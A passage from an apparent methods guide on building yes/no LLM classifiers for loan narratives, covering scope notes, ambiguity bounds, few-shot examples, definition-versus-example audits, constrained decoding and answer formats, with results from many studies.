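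The study description has only a small effect, which is good news for anyone designing a classifier that hides its target. In the climate-security task, which asks whether a UN speech treats climate change as a security threat, the coder reads in the description that permanent members of the Security Council do this more often, which is the finding the labels are meant to test. The loan equivalent would be a purpose statement, and a designer can apparently leave it out with almost no loss of accuracy.

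The climate-security codebook also shows the difference between naming a borderline case and specifying its answer. The original line for tricky cases, "Existential harm or sea-level threats without security jurisdiction", did not specify whether such speeches get a YES or a NO. A later version assigns YES only if the speech presents the harm as a direct threat and conveys urgency. A line in the loan note that read "Borderline: stock, supplies" would also name cases without specifying their answer.

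### Finding the gaps

Few designers can foresee every borderline case. Nakamura and colleagues recommend coding a small random sample by hand and revising the codebook, then running several models on more texts and reading those where the models disagree. In the loan task, models might disagree about "to renew her market licence". The designer would then decide whether a licence is a service, add a line and run the models again.

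Repeated runs of a single model are a less reliable guide to which texts are hard. The researchers ran each open-weight model ten times per text with random sampling. GPT-OSS 20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that humans disagreed on and 11% of the others. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were only 2% and 1%, so its repeated runs were almost no help in identifying hard texts.

Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the models share. In Rhodes's study of decidable and judgement-based rules, the models sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. The designer should therefore also read some narratives on which the models agree.

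### Answers that stay ambiguous

Even with the later climate-security codebook, the authors found that 24 of 200 speech segments had more than one defensible answer. Forcing a label onto such texts makes any statistic based on them look more certain than it is. Nakamura and colleagues propose *ambiguity-aware bounds*, which calculate the statistic under the most extreme ways of settling the ambiguous cases. For the share of YES answers among N texts, the bounds are:

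`lower = clear YES / N`

`upper = (clear YES + ambiguous) / N`

If 600 of 1,000 narratives clearly name a purchase and 120 are ambiguous, the true share is between 60% and 72%. This assumes the clear answers are correct, but the paper also gives a version that corrects them using a human-reviewed sample.

A designer can estimate how many of 1,000 narratives are ambiguous without reading them all. Several models answer the question for every narrative, and their disagreement roughly identifies the ambiguous ones. The designer then reads a random sample to correct the count. Suppose the models disagree on 100 narratives, and the designer reads a random 200 of the 1,000. The models disagree on 20 of those 200, but the designer finds 24 ambiguous. The models' disagreement undercounts by 4 in a fifth of the data, so the corrected estimate is 100 + 4 / 0.2 = 120.

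The method also works for regressions. Changing one text's label from 0 to 1 moves a regression coefficient up or down by a known amount, so the lower bound comes from giving each ambiguous text whichever label reduces the coefficient, and the upper bound from giving it the other label. Applying this to the study of UN speeches showed that different defensible labels could reverse the sign of an estimated effect.

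That is a worst case, since ambiguous texts are unlikely to all fall in the most damaging direction. The bounds also become too wide to be useful when ambiguity is common. A designer can still use the idea to check a combiner. If the weight on the purchase question changes sign depending on how the ambiguous narratives are coded, nobody should draw strong conclusions from that weight.

### Consistent answers can still be wrong

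A scope rationale can make answers consistent without making them valid measures of what the designer intended. For example, a note that counted any noun after "to buy" as YES would produce almost perfect agreement, but it would also accept "to buy time until the harvest".

*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) provides an example of this gap. It sorts methods for checking a model's output into levels by what their verdicts are based on, such as the model's own word or a set of known correct answers. Raters answer questions about each method, and a fixed rule converts their answers into a level, so the procedure works much like a question-based classifier. The paper gives reasons for its boundary rules. For example, another model's answer does not count as an objective source because the two models may make the same mistakes.

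After Yin made the boundary rules explicit, four fresh model instances that had not seen the author's answers agreed with one another at a kappa of about 0.77 to 0.84 on 48 to 54 methods. The paper compares this with 0.445 under a vaguer first version, but also gives 0.445 as the first-round agreement between a model and the author. The apparent rise may therefore rest on comparing a model-author pair with pairs of models.

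The explicit rules led the models to similar answers, but these often differed from Yin's. Agreement between a model and Yin was 0.549 and 0.434 in later rounds, not much different from the first round. Yin therefore treats agreement among models as evidence that others can reproduce the procedure, not that its results are valid. No independent people have rated the methods yet, so Yin's answers may be the wrong ones.

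Human coders can show the same pattern. Reich and colleagues had three trained coders decide whether online comments dealt with climate change. The researchers then discussed the same comments and agreed on their own answers. Agreement (alpha) was 0.61 among the trained coders but 0.43 between the coders and the researchers. For a more explicit topic, whether a comment dealt with a climate movement, both figures were 0.66. Training had led the coders to interpret the less explicit topic similarly, but their interpretation still differed somewhat from the researchers'.

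The person who decided what a question should measure can check validity by answering the question for a sample of narratives before seeing any model's answers. If several models' answers match one another but not that person's, the note probably omits something that its writer takes for granted.

### Consistent answers can still be uninformative

A question can also be clear and valid but fail to distinguish between narratives. If every narrative mentions the borrower's family, the correct answer to a question asking whether family is mentioned is always yes, which gives the combiner no useful information.

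Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, measured consistency separately from the ability to tell texts apart. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Here, the texts take the place of students, and versions of the judging prompt take the place of exam questions. The statistical model estimates a hidden quality for each text from its scores.

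The researchers gave each judge an original prompt and three versions with trivial changes: typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. One measure, C_V, captures how much the judge's use of its scores varies across the four prompts, so lower is better. The other, marginal reliability, is the share of variation in the estimated qualities that reflects real differences between texts instead of uncertainty in the estimates:

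`ρ = variance of estimates / (variance of estimates + average uncertainty)`

Choi and colleagues then replaced the original instructions for a dataset of chatbot dialogues with more detailed ones. The table shows their results averaged over the five criteria that the models judged, two on a yes/no scale and three on a three-point scale.

| Model | C_V, original | C_V, detailed | ρ, original | ρ, detailed |
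| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

Detailed instructions lowered the average C_V of all six models, although Llama 4 Scout's hardly changed. Reliability barely changed for most models. It was weakest on a yes/no criterion, whether a reply was understandable, where it ranged from 0.34 to 0.53 with the original instructions and from 0.36 to 0.67 with the detailed ones, below the usual threshold of 0.7.

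This was a small test on one dataset with models from 2024 and 2025, and most of the criteria used ratings. Still, it suggests that a better note is unlikely to make an uninformative question useful. Counting the YES answers in a sample is a quick way to spot such a question. If 98% of narratives get a YES, the question can separate only the remaining 2% from the rest.

### Does the model follow the note or its own idea of the word?

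A model needs the scope rationale to answer correctly only when the ordinary meaning of the question would lead to a different answer. For example, the codebook on violence in Pakistan counts a mob beating up police officers as a violent political demonstration because its "riot" category excludes clashes with state forces, although many readers would call it a riot.

*Codebook LLMs* (Halterman and Keith, 2026) studied this problem. According to Nakamura and colleagues' summary, it found that models can struggle to follow codebooks that define complex concepts in a researcher's own way, and may have particular trouble with concepts that are rare in their training data.

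Newer models do well on the same codebook by one measure, agreement with the original labels. When Nakamura and colleagues had their 13 models sort 100 of the Pakistan reports, GPT-5.5 reached an alpha of 0.64 with those labels and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.67, while the three authors averaged 0.46. On two other tasks that used the original researchers' codebooks, the best models agreed with the original coders about as well as those coders agreed with one another.

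Many of the recent models still agreed much less with a human coder on texts where the other two coders disagreed, even with detailed codebooks. The trouble with longer instructions, by contrast, appeared in small models from 2024. It is harder to judge whether 2026 models will set aside a word's usual meaning, because the replication measured agreement with human labels and did not repeat Halterman and Keith's tests of codebook-following. A model could ignore the unusual definitions and still reach a high alpha if few of the 100 reports depend on them. Swapping the definitions attached to the labels, as an audit in the next section does, would test this more directly.

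A designer can often avoid the conflict by putting the distinction into the question. For example, "Did the crowd attack the police?" needs no special definition of "riot". The loan question has a milder form of the same problem, since in ordinary English a borrower who wants "stock for her shop" has arguably said what the money will buy. "Does the narrative name a specific good or service that the loan will pay for?" is closer to the scope rationale, so the rationale doesn't have to change the question's ordinary meaning as much.

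## What do positive and negative examples teach the model?

Few-shot examples illustrate the boundary between YES and NO that a scope rationale describes. In the loan prompt, the example "to buy two sewing machines" has the answer YES, and "to expand her tailoring shop" has the answer NO. The examples are part of the prompt and don't change the model's weights, but the model tends to give the new narrative an answer that fits their pattern.

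Two cases fit many patterns, though. The designer had in mind "YES if the narrative names a good or service", but "YES if the narrative contains the word 'buy'" accounts for the same two answers, and so does "YES if it contains a number". Two more examples rule those out:

| Example | Answer | Mistaken rule that it contradicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "to buy two sewing machines" | YES | A purchase needs a price or a brand. |
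| "to expand her tailoring shop" | NO | Any stated business aim is enough. |
| "to pay her son's school fees" | YES | Only narratives with "buy" or a number count. |
| "to buy stock for her shop" | NO | Every narrative with "buy" counts. |

### Near misses and ordinary negatives

Both negatives in the table are near misses. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) traces the idea to Patrick Winston's 1970 work on concept learning. An ordinary negative, such as "she lives with her husband and three children", also gets a NO, but it doesn't eliminate any of the mistaken rules in the table.

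*MarginSel* (2025) makes the same point about examples in general. It compares a prompted model to a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the training cases closest to it, and concludes that the model learns much more from hard examples near the boundary than from easy ones. Tsymbalov (2025), in *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation*, applied the idea to yes/no checks on whether a customer's message matched one of about 250 intents. The prompt could include positive examples of the intent and the negative examples that models and people found hardest to classify.

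Direct comparisons of near misses with ordinary negatives in yes/no prompts are hard to find. The strongest numbers come from a study of training, *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, which found that during one critical phase, an added negative example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an added positive one. That may not apply to prompts, which don't change the model's weights. The case for near misses in a prompt therefore rests mainly on the reasoning in the table.

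A near miss also needs an answer that the scope rationale already determines. "To buy stock for her shop" was a bad example until the designer decided that stock alone counts as NO.

### How many examples does a current model need?

*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports the closest test to a question-based classifier. Gemini 3 Flash graded students' chemistry answers against yes/no criteria, with one criterion per call. Five examples raised accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7% over 819 decisions. They fixed 54 wrong decisions but made 32 correct ones wrong.

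*TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) tested whether examples still help when a model reasons before answering. GPT-5 and the much smaller Qwen3-8B were given either no examples or four, on five classification tasks. When GPT-5 wrote out its reasoning first, the examples added 1.0 to 3.6 percentage points of accuracy, with the largest gains on irony and sarcasm. When it answered directly, they added 0.6 to 1.5 points. Qwen3-8B gained more than 10 points in several comparisons but lost 3 in one. Examples evidently still help a strong model that reasons, but only slightly.

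More examples are not reliably better. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, had five models sort 200 news articles into four topics. The table gives F1 averaged over the topics:

| Model | No examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
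| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

The experiment's design may exaggerate the large drops for the last two models. Two examples can't cover four topics, and Dwivedi and Soni always grouped the examples by topic. A yes/no question has only two answers, so two examples are enough to show both.

How much examples help also depends on the task. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (Ovcharov, 2026) compared ten open models on Ukrainian news topics and on the outcomes of Ukrainian court cases. Examples added 24 points on average for news and 3.4 for court cases. Some of the news gain probably came from showing the models how to answer at all, since Mistral 7B scored 6.9% without examples, which is worse than guessing among the seven topics. For the court examples, Ovcharov had to cut decisions from thousands of characters to 300, which may have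 removed the facts that decided the case and made the examples less useful. A designer who shortens a loan narrative for use as an example should check that it still includes the sentence naming the purchase.

Examples may help more with questions of degree. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), models rated the severity of suicide risk in online posts. Increasing the number of examples to 32 barely changed the F1 for the separate categories (0.555 to 0.567), but the ratings followed the experts' order of severity more closely. Weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more, rose from 0.698 to 0.769. If a designer asks for a rating and sets a cutoff afterwards, examples at several points on the scale are probably worth the longer prompt.

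Some designers also write out the reasoning behind each example's answer. The evidence on this is mixed and comes mostly from mathematics and other reasoning problems. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that such examples mainly taught strong models the output format. *From Harm to Help* (2025) found that reasoning models were less accurate with them than with no examples, whereas *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that one worked example usually helped on competition problems but adding more rarely did. For a narrow question about a loan narrative, an example normally doesn't need written-out reasoning, because the scope rationale already gives the reason for the answer.

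### Order and balance

In 2021, Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same examples could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that the model was biased towards whichever label was most common among the examples.

The effect of example order is smaller in newer models but has not gone away. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples for each task, each in ten orders. Changing the order produced an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 percentage points, and changing the examples produced 2.3. For GPT-5 nano, the newest model tested, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 against 2.0). If accuracies follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 2 points means the best of ten orders scores roughly 6 points above the worst.

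No single order worked everywhere. Li and colleagues found a good one by trying many on about 250 labelled items, but the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another. Four examples have only 24 possible orders, so a designer can try several on the labelled sample and keep the best. If the answers hardly change between orders, the order doesn't matter for that question.

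Rao and Callison-Burch draw examples so that the two verdicts appear about equally often. Otherwise the model could infer from the examples how common each verdict is and favour the more common one. If 90% of narratives name a purchase, ten examples picked at random would contain about nine YES answers, and a model could do well on them by saying YES to everything. However, the model may infer from a balanced set that half of all narratives deserve a NO. Comparing the model's share of YES answers on the labelled sample with the true share shows whether this has happened, and the methods for correcting a model's prior apply here too.

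### Fixed examples or retrieved ones?

A prompt can include the same examples for every narrative, or it can draw on a bank of answered cases and include the ones most similar to each new text. To find them, software turns every text into an embedding and picks the cases whose embeddings are closest to the new text's.

Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026), in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification*, compared positive and negative examples on the yes/no task of deciding from an article's abstract whether it qualified for a review of a class of drugs. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision and recall over all cutoffs and is 1 for a perfect classifier. They averaged the results over 15 reviews and four open models.

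| Examples in the prompt | Area under the curve |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.363 |
| Three at random | 0.357 |
| Three similar, always two NO and one YES | 0.384 |
| Three most similar | 0.468 to 0.476 |

Random examples worked no better than no examples. Similar examples helped a lot. The first one alone raised the score to 0.428, which was most of the gain, and a fourth added nothing.

The result for balanced retrieval seems to conflict with the advice to balance a fixed set, probably because the answers attached to similar texts are themselves a clue. If the three closest abstracts all have the answer NO, the answer for the new one is probably NO too, and forcing the same mix every time removes that information. Proboszcz and Cichosz mention a risk of leaving retrieved examples unbalanced, which is that when they all share an answer, the model might repeat it and ignore the text.

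That risk is serious for a question-based classifier. The purchase column is supposed to record what this borrower wrote, but if the model copies its neighbours, the column records what borrowers with similar narratives wrote. A 2026 audit measured how much of retrieval's benefit comes from the neighbours' labels.

### Definitions, label names or examples?

The audit in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that ordinary accuracy scores don't show how a model chose its answer. A model that correctly labels a news report as a "rally" may have applied the codebook's definition, relied on what "rally" usually means, or copied the label of a similar example. All three normally lead to the same answer.

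Mishra and colleagues tested whether a model follows a new codebook or keeps the original mapping between labels and definitions. They gave every definition a different label without changing its text, so the definition of a rally might appear under "march". For a report of a rally, a model that follows the new codebook answers "march", and one that keeps the original mapping answers "rally".

They applied this to three political codebooks for classifying US protest reports, the reports of violence in Pakistan from the previous section, and sentences from party manifestos. Mistral 7B sorted 1,000 texts from each under ten rearrangements, with no labelled examples beyond those in the codebook entries.

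| Texts | Followed the new definitions | Kept the original mapping | Another label | Invalid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protest reports | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| Violence reports | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| Manifesto sentences | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |

The protest result is the clearest, perhaps because names like "rally" and "march" are so familiar. On the violence reports, most answers fitted neither mapping. The model's F1 there was about 0.55 with the ordinary codebook, so the scrambled definitions must have disrupted its answers even though it seldom followed them. A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, did somewhat better in a smaller test with one rearrangement, following the new definitions on 24.5% of protest reports and keeping the original mapping on 57%.

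A person who found the definition of a march printed under "rally" might assume a mistake and carry on as before, and the model may have done the same. Although the test shows that the definitions did not control the answers, it does not show that a model would ignore a sensible but unusual definition.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, used more plausible mismatches. They had nine models label toxic messages and sometimes supplied a definition from a different dataset, for instance one that required an attack on a protected group where the original counted any disruptive behaviour. The models' answers shifted towards the wrong definition, and their reported confidence did not fall. With the right definition, examples or automatically refined prompts, the models corrected only 34.8% of the errors they had made when given just the name of the category.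 Errors made with high confidence were especially persistent. Definitions thus have some effect on a model's answers, but its existing understanding of the concept limits that effect.

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on labelled texts, did not make models follow definitions more closely. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and repeated the test. In all six cases, the models became more accurate with the ordinary codebook but also kept the original mapping more often under the scrambled one, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the new definitions clearly rose in only one case, by 2 points, and fell in two. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026) similarly found that richer codebooks made open models better at classifying political events, but the higher scores did not establish that the models were applying the rules.

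### How much of the gain is the neighbours' vote?

Mishra and colleagues then restored the ordinary codebook and added examples to it, between 8 and 20 depending on the dataset. They also classified each text without a language model, by giving it the most common label among its retrieved examples. This is called nearest-neighbour voting. The scores are F1, weighted by how common each category is:

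| Texts and model | No examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Neighbours' vote alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protests, Mistral 7B | 0.658 | 0.615 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Protests, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.652 | 0.610 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Violence, Mistral 7B | 0.548 | 0.635 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Violence, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.704 | 0.732 | 0.806 | 0.760 |
| Manifestos, Mistral 7B | 0.404 | 0.396 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
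| Manifestos, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.570 | 0.515 |

Random examples did worse than similar ones in every comparison. Compared with no examples, random examples lowered the score on protest reports, made little difference on manifestos and raised the score on violence reports.

For Mistral 7B, the vote alone achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement from similar examples on the manifesto and violence texts. On the manifesto row above, for example, the vote gained 0.111, about 75% of the full prompt's 0.147. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require reading the definitions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the vote achieved only about 35% of the improvement on manifestos and 55% on violence reports, so the larger model contributed more beyond the vote. Both models were most useful when the neighbours disagreed, since the vote was at least as accurate as either model when the neighbours were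 unanimous.

Some of the gain also came from examples written by the same author as the sentence being classified. When Mishra and colleagues excluded examples from that sentence's manifesto, Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483. Loan narratives written from a shared template could inflate test scores in the same way.

Retrieval would probably help less with the purchase question than with these tasks. Two sentences about pensions usually belong to the same policy category, but two narratives about tailoring can easily differ in whether they name a purchase. Retrieval also needs a bank of answered narratives for every question. A few fixed near misses take less work to prepare, and anyone can see exactly what the model was shown.

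### When examples and definitions disagree

The last part of the audit set definitions against examples. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two categories, such as "assassination" and "terrorism", and kept the retrieved texts the same. In one version the examples kept their old labels. In the other, the researchers relabelled them to match the swapped definitions. The table shows F1 measured against the new mapping:

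| Texts | Mistral 7B, old labels | Mistral 7B, matching labels | Llama 3.3 70B, old labels | Llama 3.3 70B, matching labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protests | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Violence | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Manifestos | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Part of each score comes from categories whose definitions did not change. When every definition changed, Mistral scored 0.02 if the examples kept their old labels and 0.49 to 0.70 if the labels matched the new definitions. Models that had seemed unable to adopt a new mapping mostly adopted it once the examples matched it, although they still tended to score slightly lower than with the original codebook.

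Misleading examples also led Llama 3.3 70B to give answers that contradicted correct definitions. With the ordinary codebook and swapped example labels, the model switched 79% of its "assassination" and "terrorism" answers to the other category, compared with 20% for the pair of protest categories and 9% for the pair of manifesto categories. Without the codebook, the figures were 89%, 69% and 71%. The written definitions therefore greatly reduced the effect of the swapped labels in the protest and manifesto datasets, but only slightly in the dataset with assassination and terrorism.

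Replacing the familiar category names with neutral identifiers also brought the models' answers closer to the new definitions, even though the examples still conflicted with those definitions. Agreement on protest reports rose from 0.22 to 0.48 for Mistral and from 0.28 to 0.45 for Llama. The answers to a yes/no prompt contain no category names, but the key word in the question probably has a similar effect. This is another reason to ask whether "the crowd attacked the police" instead of giving "riot" a special meaning.

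All of these results come from open-weight models released in 2023 and 2024, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and the retrieval tests ran them at reduced numerical precision. Current frontier models may give written definitions more weight, so the percentages shouldn't be assumed to hold for them. The audit also swapped whole definitions between categories, whereas a designer usually wants to move one boundary slightly, and it did not test a single mislabelled example among correct ones. The safest inference is that examples can override a definition they contradict and make the model more likely to apply one they agree with.

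### One mismatched example in the loan prompt

Suppose the designer wrote the examples first, when "to buy stock for her shop" still seemed specific enough for a YES. The later scope rationale counts stock alone as NO, but nobody updates the example. The prompt now contains both:

> **Scope:** "Stock" or "supplies" alone counts as NO.
>
> **Example:** "to buy stock for her shop": YES

Suppose a new narrative asks for money "to buy supplies for her salon". Under the note, the answer is NO, but the closest example suggests YES. If the model follows the example, the criterion for YES widens from "names a particular good" to "names any category of goods" for all similar narratives. Suppose 600 narratives in a set of 5,000 mention only stock or supplies. Up to 600 answers could then change because of that one example.

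The error can also change the prediction. Loan B in the first section had the answers 0, 1 and 0, and the vote predicted that it would expire because two answers were NO. If its narrative asks for supplies, the mismatched example changes the first answer to 1, and the vote predicts that the loan will be funded.

A mismatch can also arise when the note and the answer are both right. For example, a narrative might open with "to improve her shop" and mention a freezer three sentences later. The correct answer for the whole narrative is YES, but if the designer quotes only the opening, the prompt pairs a general aim with YES. Each example has to include the evidence for its answer.

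Each example must be labeled with the correct answer to the question in the prompt. If a designer used narratives from funded loans as positives and those from expired loans as negatives, the examples would teach the model to answer a different question, whether the loan was funded, and would reveal the target.

### Testing the examples with the note

Because the note and the examples affect each other, testing them separately can mislead. A designer can run four versions of the prompt on the labelled sample, leaving out the narratives used as examples: the question alone, the question with the note, the question with the examples, and the question with both. If the examples alone do as well as the full prompt, the note may have little effect, and the designer should check the model's answers on narratives that resemble none of the examples.

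A small version of the audit then tests whether the model follows the note at the boundary. The designer temporarily reverses one decision, so that stock alone counts as YES, and runs the narratives that mention only stock or supplies:

1. with the new note and the old example
2. with the old note and the new example
3. with both changed

If the answers change only when the example does, the example sets the boundary, and later revisions of the note have to keep it. If the answers don't change even in the third run, the model is using its own definition of a purchase, and rewording the question is more likely to help than adding examples. Narratives that name a freezer or a sewing machine should get the same answer in all three runs. If those answers change too, the edit has affected more than the intended boundary.

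## Should the model answer only yes or no, or reason first?

The loan prompt ends with "Answer with one word, YES or NO." This instruction is one of four common ways to get a yes/no answer from a language model, and the four methods can give different answers.

### Four ways to get an answer

If only an instruction restricts the model to yes or no, it can still reply "The narrative mentions stock, so probably yes." Software then has to find the answer in that sentence. If it can't, the answer is left blank in the table or, in the design by Griffin and colleagues, recorded as NO.

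The second way is to ask for JSON, a text format that programs can read easily, such as `{"answer": "YES"}`. The model may not comply. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested six open-weight models, which produced valid JSON 65% of the time when the prompt only asked for it and 96% when software enforced it.

That enforcement is constrained decoding, the third way. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Constrained decoding sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

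`P_C(token) = P(token) / Z` for a permitted token, and 0 for any other

Here Z is the total probability that the model originally gave to the permitted tokens. Suppose that the model has read "to buy stock for her shop" and gives YES a probability of 0.30, NO 0.20 and all other tokens together 0.50. If only YES and NO are permitted, Z is 0.50:

`P_C(YES) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60`

`P_C(NO) = 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40`

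The fourth way is to read these probabilities without generating any text. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with open models. Its prompt ended where the answer would begin, and the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" at that position were rescaled to add up to 1. In the example, this gives the same 0.60. This number shows the designer that the model was close to undecided, which a one-word answer would not.

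### What the discarded half might have meant

Masking keeps the ratio of YES to NO at 3 to 2 but discards half of the model's probability. That half could mean several things.

Some of the probability may belong to other spellings, such as "Yes" or "yes". This is mostly harmless, and software can add the probabilities of the different spellings together before rescaling.

The 0.50 could also belong to "The", as the start of a sentence like "The narrative mentions stock but no particular item, so NO." Suppose all of it is on "The", and 80% of the sentences that start this way end in NO. If the model could finish its sentence, it would answer NO with probability 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.60, but the constrained answer is YES.

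Finally, the 0.50 could belong to "Unclear". The model then had an answer that the format did not allow.

Older chat models often showed such conflicts. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the most probable first token with the answer the model then wrote for multiple-choice questions. For Llama 2 7B, the two differed 51.4% of the time, and accuracy was 34.9% when scored by the first token and 41.0% when scored by the written answer. Current models follow format instructions better, but a designer can easily check for the problem by recording Z. If Z is often low for a question, a few unconstrained replies will show what the model would otherwise write.

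A high Z does not make the rescaled number a reliable probability. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) points out that rescaling does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.60 are right 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B gave its chosen option a probability of at least 0.999 on 87% of questions, although its accuracy was 73.9%.

Even a badly calibrated score can help rank answers by how doubtful they are. In yes/no checks on customer messages, Tsymbalov rejected the model's answer and sent the message to a person when the higher of the two probabilities fell below a threshold. A threshold of 0.70 would also send the narrative about stock to a person. The threshold should come from the labelled sample, since a score of 0.70 is not equally reliable across models.

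### Does the required format make answers worse?

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models did worse on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a structured format. Many researchers blamed constrained decoding and tried to design better decoders.

In April 2026, Lee and colleagues separated two possible causes: the format request, which is in the prompt before the model writes anything, and the masking. They gave models the same prompt with and without masking and compared both with free-form answers on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles.

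For the open-weight models, average accuracy was 61.5% with free-form answers, 57.3% when the prompt specified a format, and 55.7% when software also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from specifying the format in the prompt. Lee and colleagues also ran significance tests on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 with a significant effect, 36 showed it even without enforcement.

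Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or nothing from the request. Masking did not hurt them in JSON, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when software enforced XML instead. It filled the answer field with placeholder text instead of doing the calculation. A designer who enforces a format should probably choose one that the model's developer supports.

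*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) suggests that requiring JSON lowers accuracy more when the task is close to the model's limit. JSON made little difference on easy mathematics. On the hardest problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.3% with free reasoning and 88.7% in JSON, but two other closed models did much worse in JSON. A Claude Haiku model fell from 88.7% to 52.5%, and GPT-4o mini fell from 62.3% to 34.3%.

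### When masking can't reduce accuracy

In October 2026, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, proved that masking does no harm under certain conditions. The proof compares the probability of the correct answer with and without masking. If the answer has T tokens, masking divides its probability by the value of Z at each step:

`P_C(correct) = P(correct) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × ... × Z_T)`

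No Z can exceed 1, so the probability of the correct answer can only rise or stay the same. The proof makes three main assumptions:

- The prompt, the expected format and any reasoning before the answer are the same with and without masking.
- The permitted outputs include the correct answer.
- A reply that software can't read in the expected format counts as wrong.

The third assumption matters a great deal in the loan example. Masking raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.30 to 0.60 if YES is correct, and from 0.20 to 0.40 if NO is correct. Both can rise because, in the proof, the other 0.50 is wrong either way. But if that 0.50 consists of sentences that someone reads to the end, and 80% of them end in NO, the unmasked model answers NO 60% of the time. Masking would then lower the probability of a correct NO from 0.60 to 0.40.

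Experiments on eleven open models supported the proof. With the same prompt and expected format, masking consistently matched or improved accuracy. The gains were larger, up to 17.4%, when the mask also used known facts about the answer, for example that it must have exactly four letters. Allowing only YES and NO is a constraint of this kind.

One result seems to contradict the proof. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had a 1.5-billion-parameter model turn meeting requests into calendar entries. The model always produced valid JSON, whether or not software enforced it, but enforcement cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a half-hour meeting. If the proof is right, masking alone can't cause this drop when every correct entry is permitted. Enforcement may have ruled out the layout the model would otherwise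 have used, or the two set-ups may have differed in some other way.

### Does any of this apply to yes/no classification?

These experiments mostly used mathematics and puzzles, where a model may need to write out many steps. A narrow question about a loan narrative needs few or none, so the format should reduce accuracy less.

The available results on classification fit this expectation but don't settle it. *Using Vision Language Foundation Models to Generate Plant Simulation Configurations* (2026) reports from a review of earlier work that structured output improved tasks such as information extraction but hurt complex reasoning. In *Task Complexity Matters*, Huang and Wang (2026) asked for JSON in all their tests of sentiment analysis. Qwen3-32B reached an F1 of 98.2% when classifying film reviews as positive or negative without examples or extended reasoning. They didn't compare this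 with free-form output, but JSON can't have lowered the score by more than 1.8 points.

In one of Ray's tests, small models judged whether short logical expressions were true or false. Enforcing JSON lowered the share of correct answers from 36.8% to 33.3%, but raised the share that were both correct and usable by software from 27.2% to 33.3%, because so many replies were malformed without it. All of these scores are worse than guessing, so the models were too weak for us to learn much about current ones from this task.

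For the loan question, a plain YES or NO is the safest format because the model has little to get wrong. A program that needs JSON can wrap the answer itself.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

Writing a reasoning trace lets the model compare the narrative with the scope rationale before it answers, but it also takes more time and money.

System1-Arena is the broadest recent comparison. Chen and colleagues tested 29 models on 78,362 questions from 87 tasks, including text classification, content moderation, forecasting and code. Some questions were yes/no, and others had several options or an ordered scale. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could and otherwise used the lowest setting.

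They also scored each model's probabilities with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

`Brier = Σ (p(option) − t(option))²`

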